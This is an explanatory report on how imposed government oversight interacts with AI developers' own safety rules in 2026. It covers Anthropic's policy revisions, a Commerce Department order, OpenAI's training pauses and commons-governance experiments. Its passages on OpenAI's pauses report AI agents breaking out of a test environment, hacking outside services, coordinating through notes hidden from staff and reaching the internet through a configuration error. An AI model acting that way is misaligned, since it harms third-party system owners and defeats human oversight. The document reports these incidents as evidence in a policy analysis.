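# How externally imposed oversight affects self-organised governance in AI development

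## What counts as self-organised and what counts as imposed

Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have written rules for themselves, mostly as published safety policies and joint pledges. Meanwhile, governments have passed laws, issued orders and suggested that more laws and orders may follow.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was subject to both self-organised and imposed governance in the summer of 2026. It publishes a safety policy that it can rewrite. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a trust that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic must post the new text by the day it takes effect. It published five versions between February and July.

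On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and it did so the same day. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no say in the order, whereas it needed no outside agreement for the five revisions of its policy.

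Outside oversight might displace the rules that a field makes for itself. It might also push companies to write rules they would otherwise have put off, turn a promise into a legal duty, or give officials a tool that they then use for something else.

### From a company's own policy to a government order

Self-organised governance means rules that the actors in a field make, monitor and enforce among themselves. Imposed oversight means rules or supervision from a body outside the field, usually a state, that the actors cannot decline. Few real arrangements fit either definition completely, because different people can write the rules, check compliance and punish breaches. So it helps to ask who does each of these, and what happens to a company that refuses to take part.

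| Arrangement | Example | Who writes the rules | Who checks and enforces | Can a company decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | The company, with outside reviewers it selects | Yes, and it can rewrite the policy |
| Joint pledge | White House Accord, September 2026 | The signatories, here together with the White House | Each signatory, with an auditor it brings in | Yes |
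| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers | The members | The members, mostly through peer pressure | Yes, by staying out |
| Supervised self-regulation | FINRA, the body that polices US stockbrokers | The industry body, with a public agency's approval | The industry body, and the agency can overrule it | Not if it wants to do that business |
| Statute | California's law on frontier AI | The legislature | The state's attorney general | Only by leaving the law's reach |
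| One-off order | The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 | A government department | The same department | No |

Even a company at the top of the table can limit its own discretion a little. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, though the review does not cover results. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi still reads the policy as a plan of action that depends on trust, because the company can change it whenever it likes.

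People often overlook the middle rows. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) usefully distinguishes review from accountability, though its publisher runs self-regulation programmes and has an interest in the conclusion. When a developer lets officials look at a model, the two sides exchange information, but accountability also requires a standard, an independent evaluator, and some way to compare what the company did with what it promised. A government review programme can lack all three, and an industry can set them up without a statute.

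### Three arrangements that straddle the line

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord has no legal force, but President Trump hosted the event and signed the page himself, and the signatories accepted a line about possibly writing its steps into law later, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes. That line carries a regulatory threat, the prospect that the state will impose rules if a field does not govern itself. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did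 not sign, which suggests that companies could refuse. On that evidence the Accord counts as self-organised, with a government as its sponsor.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the imposed end than its name suggests. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers, and the code sets out one way to meet them. A developer may refuse to sign the code but must still meet the duties. Independent experts drafted the code with many participants, including companies, and its content owes much to the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* states that companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's rules and for those of California and New York. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the objection that the Act leaves private actors to define the risks that matter most.

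The review that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026 is the hardest to classify as self-organised or imposed. Developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order expressly creates no licensing power, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) predicted that taking part could become close to mandatory, because companies that decline might attract national security scrutiny.

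The letter to Anthropic came ten days later, under a separate power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence. Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which says it had worked with the US government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Every developer now knows that the department can take a model off the market in an evening. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the administration's arrangements a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, although the framework was still unpublished. Whether such a review is voluntary depends on what companies expect to happen if they refuse, which an outsider cannot learn from the text of an order.

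### Free-riding, external harm, capture and diversion

In arguments about who should make the rules, people usually doubt self-governance because of free-riding and external harm, and the state because of capture and diversion.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without showing the same restraint. If one developer holds back a model for two months of safety work, everyone gains from the lower risk, including a rival that did no such work and used the two months to win customers. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to meet its most demanding standards alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

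External harm is damage that a group's conduct causes to people outside the group. A group can eliminate free-riding among its members and still cause external harm, because the members may agree on rules that suit them but seriously harm others. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times. The owners of those systems had no say in how the developers chose to contain the agents.

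Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms steer the regulator towards their own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, accused an Anthropic co-founder of pursuing it by spreading fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge and did not believe it. But even a rule that firms sincerely support can protect incumbents while reducing risk. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that mandatory tests before release would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

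Diversion is the use of oversight powers for an aim other than the one that justified them. Unlike capture, which benefits firms, it benefits officials. The June order gives agencies a part in choosing which organisations get early access to a model, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told reporters that this could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The letter to Anthropic raised the same suspicion, because the defence department had declared the company a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) records the speculation and notes that the Commerce Department could end it by publishing its reasons.

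### Three claims that people run together

People may want governments to leave AI developers alone for several reasons. They may think a field organises itself better than outsiders can, since insiders understand the technology and can revise a rule in weeks. They may think outside rules damage the rules a field already has through crowding out, in which an outside rule or incentive weakens a group's own cooperation. For instance, members may stop policing each other once an inspector does it. Or they may think states will use oversight powers for other ends.

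None of these claims implies another. Outside rules could crowd out a field's own rules and still be an improvement, if the field's were poor. A government could abuse its powers over an industry that governs itself badly. And insiders could be the better rule-makers even where regulators are honest and the law leaves the industry's own rules intact.

Anthropic has denied that the AI field can govern itself well enough, but it has also objected to how the government used its power. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in November 2026 that voluntary measures are insufficient and that only law can secure wide compliance. In June, Anthropic had objected to the Commerce Department's letter, arguing that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that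 is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

The claims also need different evidence. Testing whether insiders make better rules requires looking at results, above all the harm to outsiders. Detecting crowding out requires knowing what a field's own rules achieved before the state intervened and what happened to them afterwards. Whether diversion occurred depends on officials' reasons, which they seldom publish.

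### Why the evidence is hard to read

Regulation tends to arrive where self-governance has failed or looks about to. Regulated industries may well have more accidents than unregulated ones for this reason, even if regulation doesn't cause them. Mondaq traces the June review to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, so a comparison of the months before and after June will show oversight and danger rising together. The same bias can make self-governance look more effective than it is, since a low-risk field can keep its own rules for decades without testing them.

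There is also no unregulated AI industry to serve as a comparison. American developers have always been subject to general law, and the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over deceptive claims about AI without an AI-specific statute. The same few companies sell their models in California and in Europe, so a rule in one place can change what they do everywhere. They also wrote their policies with legislation in mind. Anthropic (2026) recalls hoping that its 2023 policy would inform AI laws, so a similarity between a company's policy and a later statute does not by itself show which influenced the other.

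Comparing institutions across different kinds of AI presents a related difficulty. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, on six criteria that include legitimacy and accountability. The most capable systems had the weakest institutions around them. This may be because capable AI defeats oversight or because the companies designed weak commitments. Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the ratings are also one person's judgement.

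Even a well-documented event can support opposite readings. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outran safety research. Anthropic blamed ambiguous tests, requirements that no company could easily meet alone, and an anti-regulatory political climate. A sceptic of self-governance will conclude that Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition. But if the political climate mattered, the absence of state support also contributed, which suggests that a lack of oversight can weaken self-governance.

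Researchers use laboratory experiments and older technologies as substitutes for direct evidence about AI developers. In an experiment, they can assign an outside rule to some groups and withhold it from others, which nobody can do with AI developers. Older technologies such as nuclear power and radio have decades of records. Findings from either source do not necessarily apply to a handful of very rich companies whose products change every few months.

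### The main actors and rules in December 2026

- Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive wants mandatory testing by public agencies or organisations they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
- OpenAI called in June for a binding national safety framework with compulsory tests before release, as The Decoder reports.
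- Google DeepMind has a safety framework broadly similar to Anthropic's.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing centre, has agreements with all three of these developers, and with Microsoft and xAI, to examine new models.
- The National Security Agency has the final word on which models fall under the June review.
- The Commerce Department administers the export controls that it used against Anthropic.
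- The White House Accord commits its six signatories to meet regularly and develop common standards.
- Congress has before it several bipartisan bills on audits, incident reporting and powers to shut down dangerous systems, none of them yet law, according to a November survey by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.
- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.
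- New York's RAISE Act, which also requires published frameworks, takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028.
- Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and adds duties for its developer, once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
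- Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and took part in the trials of Fable's safeguards.

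## The argument that a field governs itself better

Many people who want governments to leave AI developers alone argue that the developers would make better rules themselves. They draw on an economist's point about knowledge and on a political scientist's research into fisheries, forests and irrigation. The argument has four premises:

1. The knowledge behind good rules lies scattered among the people who do the work.
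2. People who deal with each other repeatedly can watch one another and punish anyone who breaks the rules.
3. They can revise their rules faster than a legislature or an agency can.
4. Outsiders lack all three advantages.

If these premises hold, rules made inside a field should suit the work better than rules from outside, and members should follow them more reliably. The conclusion is a comparison, so a field's poor record refutes it only if a state would have done better.

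### What practitioners know

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning, that a planner would need facts no single person has, such as which machine stands half idle and whose skills would be more useful elsewhere. The people on the spot know these facts, but much of the detail disappears when they turn them into statistics for a central office. Hayek thought prices solve this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

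By the same reasoning, engineers who train AI models know things that a regulator learns late or never, such as which safeguards work and what they cost. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Its first safety policy, in 2023, required strong protection against users who want help with chemical or biological weapons, so its engineers developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic concluded that the whole set of safeguards was feasible at a reasonable cost, which nobody could have known before someone built them.

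But Hayek trusted prices, rather than committees of producers, to combine what people know. Nobody trades the risk that a model will help to make a weapon, so no price reflects what people know about it. If five companies agree on one rule for the whole field, they are doing central planning on a small scale, and they face the difficulty Hayek described, that planners cannot gather all the knowledge spread among many people.

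Companies also know less about their own systems than the argument requires. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents had cooperated for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that its staff did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive said that closely monitoring agents' logs was basic practice. Outsiders can notice some problems before the company does. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, Transluce, an outside evaluator, described agents, apparently OpenAI's, trying to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

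Practitioners probably know best how burdensome a safeguard is and whether it can work, but they have no such advantage in knowing how their systems have affected other people.

### Monitoring and punishment among people who meet again

Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a common pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Elinor Ostrom answered him in *Governing the Commons* (1990) by documenting irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, forests and alpine pastures that their users had governed themselves, some of them for centuries. According to Garrido-Merchán's summary in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argued that Hardin had described land that anyone could use, whereas most real commons have members and rules.

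People who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce their own rules with little effort. When farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next farmer in line watches the one whose turn is ending, so they don't need an inspector. A small fine or a scolding can be enough for a first offence, because the offender has to go on living among the neighbours. Researchers have separately tested, in experiments, whether people also follow a rule better because they chose it themselves.

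From these cases Ostrom drew eight design principles that long-lived arrangements tend to share. Frontier developers satisfy few of them.

| Principle | What it requires | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and what belongs to it | Weak: about a dozen companies have safety frameworks, but a newcomer can train a model without joining anything |
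| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the place, and users contribute in line with what they take | Partial: companies fit rules to their own models, but careful ones pay for safety that everyone enjoys |
| Collective choice | Most people under the rules can help to change them | Partial: each company rewrites its own policy and has no say in a rival's |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Weak: companies mostly report on themselves |
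| Graduated sanctions | Penalties grow with the seriousness of the breach | Absent: no company can penalise another |
| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Absent: rivals argue in blog posts and the press |
| Right to organise | Outside authorities do not challenge the group's right to make its own rules | Contested |
| Nested layers | Small bodies work inside larger ones | Partial: company boards, an industry forum and state laws exist, and developers plan a standards body, but the layers barely connect |

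Monitoring is harder for AI companies than for farmers, because companies cannot see each other's training runs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both OpenAI and Anthropic brought in METR, an independent evaluator, after the incidents of July 2026. METR is the nearest thing the field has to one of Ostrom's monitors, but it does not answer to an association of developers, and each company invited it in only after something had gone wrong.

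Ostrom's principle about outside authorities concerns what states do to self-organised rules. The US government has encouraged developers to organise, most visibly when the president hosted the signing of the White House Accord in September. It has also pressed Anthropic to relax its usage policies, which do not allow customers to use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of the week to do so, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* in The Indian Express. This fits Ostrom's principle only loosely, since Hegseth was a customer pressing one supplier, not an authority forbidding a group to organise.

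Competition law is a more direct obstacle. Courts can treat an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as collusion, even if their purpose is safety. In a September statement that Nolan quotes, Anthropic called for a mechanism to coordinate the pace of development, and the first quality it asked for was that the mechanism be "lawful". A state that wants developers to restrain one another may therefore have to give them permission first.

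A poor score on this list does not prove that self-governance must fail. Ostrom's principles are patterns she found in arrangements that lasted, and a field whose first safety policy dates from 2023 has had little time to set up courts and penalties. A deeper weakness in the comparison is that fishermen who empty a fishery lose their own living, whereas much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on people who do not build models. Garrido-Merchán applies the principles to resources that communities pool, such as data and computing power, where this difficulty is smaller.

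### Five labs and one safety measure

A simple calculation shows which problems a club of developers can solve. Suppose each of five labs can adopt a safety measure, such as an extra month of testing before a release. Each adoption costs the adopting lab 10 and yields total benefits of 50. In Case A, each of the five labs gains 4 from every adoption and the public gains 30. In Case B, each lab gains only 1 and the public gains 45.

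| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's result if it alone adopts | 4 − 10 = −6 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Each lab's result if all five adopt | 5 × 4 − 10 = 10 | 5 × 1 − 10 = −5 |
| A lab's result if only the other four adopt | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Public's gain if all five adopt | 5 × 30 = 150 | 5 × 45 = 225 |
| Net gain to labs and public together if all five adopt | 200 | 200 |

In Case A, no lab acts alone, although every lab gains 10 if all act. Once they have agreed to act, each is tempted to drop out quietly because it would get 16 instead of 10. A penalty above 6 removes this temptation.

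The labs may not need a formal penalty. Suppose they face the same choice every year and, once one lab defects, the others abandon the measure for good. A lab that defects gets 16 this year and nothing afterwards, while a lab that complies gets 10 every year. If a lab values next year's gains at a fraction *d* of this year's, complying is worth 10 ÷ (1 − *d*), which is at least 16 when *d* is 0.375 or more. So a lab that cares even moderately about the future keeps to the measure. This is the logic behind Ostrom's villages, but it depends on two conditions that AI developers may not meet.

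One condition is that the other labs detect cheating quickly. If they take two years, the defector collects 16 twice, and *d* has to be at least 0.61. The other condition is that the labs keep dealing with each other. If a lab expects that whichever company first reaches some decisive level of capability will win everything, it will put little weight on later rounds, and the threat of losing its rivals' cooperation will do little to deter it.

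Case B is worse for the argument. Each lab loses 5 even if all five adopt the measure, so they would vote it down even if they could enforce it perfectly. The world then loses the same 200 as in Case A, although no lab has cheated or failed to monitor the others. Better self-organisation cannot help, because the people with most to gain have no vote.

Something has to make the labs take the public's stake into account. Legal liability could do this even if it didn't cover the whole harm. The club would choose the measure if adopting it saved each lab more than 5 in damages. If it saved each lab more than 9, each would adopt it even if no other lab did.

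Suppose a sixth developer never joined, and that it too gains 4 from every adoption in Case A, a share that previously went to the public. It gains 20 from the five members' restraint and gives up nothing, while each member nets 10. If it joined, it would net 24 − 10 = 14, so it stays out, and the club cannot penalise it.

The five labs could tolerate this newcomer if it only free-rode, but by skipping the testing month it can also win customers from the labs that observe it. If each careful lab loses another 3 as a result, the gain from defecting rises from 6 to 9, and a penalty of 8 is no longer enough to deter it. Once the loss exceeds 10, all five are better off scrapping the rule. A club can survive this if it controls something the newcomer needs. Otherwise it needs a rule that also binds non-members, and usually only a state can impose one.

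### Speed, and what outsiders can do

Companies can rewrite their rules quickly. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic's policy had gone through eight versions in less than three years. Readers of version 3.0, published in February 2026, pointed out that its definition of a doubled pace of AI progress could mean either faster gains in what AI can do or more productive researchers. According to its changelog, Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, five weeks later. In late April, it gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A legislature would have struggled to make either change by summer.

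A company that can repair its own rules quickly can loosen them just as quickly. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It also extended the limit to six months, to avoid lower-quality, rushed testing. The extension may well have been sensible, and a company hiding its failures would not have reported a three-day delay. But Anthropic had missed the deadline and also set the new one. Slower revision would delay the repair of bad rules, but it would also help protect good rules that have become burdensome to follow.

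Outsiders also have some advantages. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market within a day, so a state can act quickly when it uses a power it already has. Public bodies can also acquire technical knowledge by hiring specialists and testing models themselves. One of the incidents that led Anthropic to pause some of its training last summer occurred during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. These bodies still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which puts them at a disadvantage. But a government can compel companies that never joined a self-governing group and can act for people outside it, which the group can't do however much expertise it has.

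### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

The policy that Anthropic published in September 2023 was the first of its kind and remains the fullest test of the argument. It was built on if-then commitments. If a model showed a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place, and if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, it would pause. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

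For two years, much of this worked as its designers had hoped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. GovAI counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic, and at first no law required them to. Lawmakers later used these frameworks as models. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards even though it could not establish whether its models had crossed the relevant threshold.

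That decision does not fit the five-lab calculation. Protection against biological weapons benefits the public far more than the developer, as in Case B, so a company that counted only its own gains would not have paid for it alone. Anthropic's staff presumably cared about more than the company's gains, and the cost was bearable. But the company also narrowed the standard in the same month. In what it called a minor revision, it changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand. The previous version had excluded only those working for a state.

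The larger retreat came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did, but it removed the commitment to pause. It also moved more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that under version 2, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

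Anthropic's three reasons all bear on the argument for self-governance. The company found that its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models arrived before such studies ended, so the people closest to the technology lacked the knowledge that their own rule required.

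Anthropic's next reason was that it could not meet the higher requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judges that the strongest level of security for AI models is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. By its account, the policy was always meant to rely on governments, which it had hoped would require the most demanding safeguards of everyone by the time it needed them.

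Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, defended the change on its merits rather than as a reluctant concession. As thezvi summarises his defence, nobody knew enough in 2023 to choose binding commitments wisely, and a company that binds itself to a mistaken rule will later regret it. He also argued that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. Everyone involved was under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because finding that it had could have forced the company to stop work. A rule with a softer penalty might produce a more honest assessment.

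The critics replied that a promise is not a commitment if whoever made it can rewrite it. Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy firmly bound the company. He agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he complained that the company had gained trust and recruits from a promise it should never have made. Ruben Bloom recalled that people at Anthropic had assured him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and it had dropped that assurance too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing sceptic of AI companies, said that he had never believed in the policy.

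Anthropic's old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, so the commitment had always been conditional. But the condition was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct people who overlooked it. GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first, but later came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break under pressure. They still feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

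Karnofsky's defence weakens the case for self-governance even if it is entirely right. If a company should not bind itself because it cannot foresee what it will need to do, outsiders can learn its intentions from its policy but have little assurance that it will act on them when that would require a large sacrifice. Anthropic's record fits this reading. It kept its rule when compliance meant building better classifiers, and replaced it before compliance could mean stopping.

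The new version relies on publicity instead. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Such goals can still have an effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one of them nearly three months early by building an automated system that finds ways round its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had met it. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changed thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research.

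### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in its own safety framework. Forlini reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to halting development at that point. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, using roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

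The case counts in favour of self-governance. No law required the pause, OpenAI had no agreement with its rivals, and delay is expensive in this industry. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, however, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to. In the spring, GovAI had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and thezvi had promised to admit his error publicly if it did so for an extended period at real cost.

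But OpenAI acted only after its models had broken into other companies' systems, and its remedy soon failed. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company's own monitoring caught this and that OpenAI then suspended training of its most powerful models until 1 October. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company had to agree that they were sufficient.

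OpenAI also used the second pause to write new rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed requiring developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. An agency would probably have needed far longer to produce rules this specific, which supports the premise about speed. Anthropic's history raises the question of whether OpenAI will keep these rules when they become burdensome.

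When OpenAI decided to pause, lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several of its senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The pauses therefore show that a developer can stop voluntarily, but not that it would have done so without outside pressure.

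The companies also made these decisions separately. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals, and that agreement looked difficult. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than ad hoc decisions.

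Many people inside the companies agree. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements. At the end of November, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their calls for tighter rules and cited their own voluntary pauses (Grande, 2026). Large developers may profit from rules that burden smaller rivals, so their support is weak evidence that a law would be good. It is better evidence that their own arrangements have limits, because the argument for self-governance relies on these practitioners' knowledge, and they are asking for rules that also bind companies that would never join those arrangements.

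## Rules imposed and rules chosen: experiments and field comparisons

Binding government rules, which many employees of frontier AI developers want, may weaken the rules these companies already have. An outside rule can change people's motives. A villager who takes little wood from a shared forest out of duty may come to see the forest as the inspector's responsibility. An outside rule can also make the group's own monitoring seem unnecessary, so neighbours stop watching one another even though they care as much as before. Or people who used to do more than the new legal minimum can come to treat it as enough.

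A law can make the public safer even if it leads the best performers to do less. Suppose one lab tests its models for ten weeks before release and another for two, and a law then requires five. If both do exactly what the law requires, average testing falls from six weeks to five, but the public may still be safer because the most dangerous release would probably have come from the lab that tested for two weeks. Experimenters have rarely tested this effect because they usually set the legal standard at the level that is best for the group, which nobody can improve on. They have studied motives and monitoring much more closely.

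### Why a rule might change motives

*Motivation crowding in environmental protection* (d'Adda, 2011) reviews several explanations economists give for the change in motives. People may stop caring how well they make a decision when they feel that a rule has taken it away from them. Others restrain themselves partly to show their neighbours, or themselves, that they are decent, and restraint is much weaker evidence of decency once the law requires it. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and punctuality did not recover after the centres dropped the fine.

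Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, whom d'Adda cites, argue that this kind of crowding out is more likely when people see a rule as controlling, when it reduces their say, and when they already have norms of cooperation. If they are right, outside rules do the most damage in groups that already cooperate and so need them least. D'Adda's experiment gives this some support. She let 78 Bolivian villagers donate part of a sum of money to plant trees beside their water source, and reminded some of them what others would approve of. The reminders raised donations from individualistic villagers, while those active in community life responded less.

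### The firewood game

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999; published in *World Development* in 2000) reports a much-cited experiment on whether a government quota would crowd out restraint. The researchers recruited 112 people from three rural areas of Colombia, most of whom knew each other and depended on local forests.

They played in groups of eight. In each round, everyone privately chose how many months, from none to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting more raised a player's own earnings, but the more the group collected, the more it lowered everyone's earnings by eroding the soil and spoiling the water. The group did best if each person spent one month collecting, which earned each player 645 points. Eight purely selfish players would each spend six months and earn about 155. The researchers paid one peso per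 point, and the average player went home with slightly more than a day's minimum wage.

After eight to eleven silent rounds, the researchers let nine groups talk for three minutes between rounds, though players could not threaten anyone or arrange side payments. The other five groups stayed silent and faced a government quota of one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in each round, and inspected players lost 100 points for every month over the quota. The expected penalty was therefore 6.25 points per extra month, too little to make a selfish player obey the quota. Standard theory still predicted a small improvement, with selfish players cutting back from six months to five and earning 268 points.

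| | Before the change, first eight rounds | After the change, first nine rounds | Last three rounds before | Last three rounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota groups: months of collecting | 4.32 | 3.40 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| Quota groups: earnings per round | 377 | 449 | 403 | 366 |
| Talking groups: months of collecting | 4.39 | 3.53 | 4.40 | 3.54 |
| Talking groups: earnings per round | 370 | 471 | 369 | 470 |

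With the quota, the average time spent collecting wood fell below two months in the first round, and earnings averaged 537 points over the first three rounds. Then players got used to the weak consequences of exceeding the quota and realised that others were exceeding it too. By the end they were taking as much wood as before. The groups that talked improved less at first but kept their gains.

Over the whole second stage, the quota groups earned more than they had without the quota and took slightly less wood than the groups that talked. The evidence of harm comes from the last three rounds, when earnings fell from 403 to 366, a drop that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). One of the five quota groups earned 641 points a round at the end, while earnings in the other four fell from 373 to 296.

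Fines deducted from earnings account for part of the fall. A player who takes 4.13 months is 3.13 over the quota and can expect to lose about 20 points a round, roughly half of the 37-point drop. Outside the experiment, a government could spend the fines on the village.

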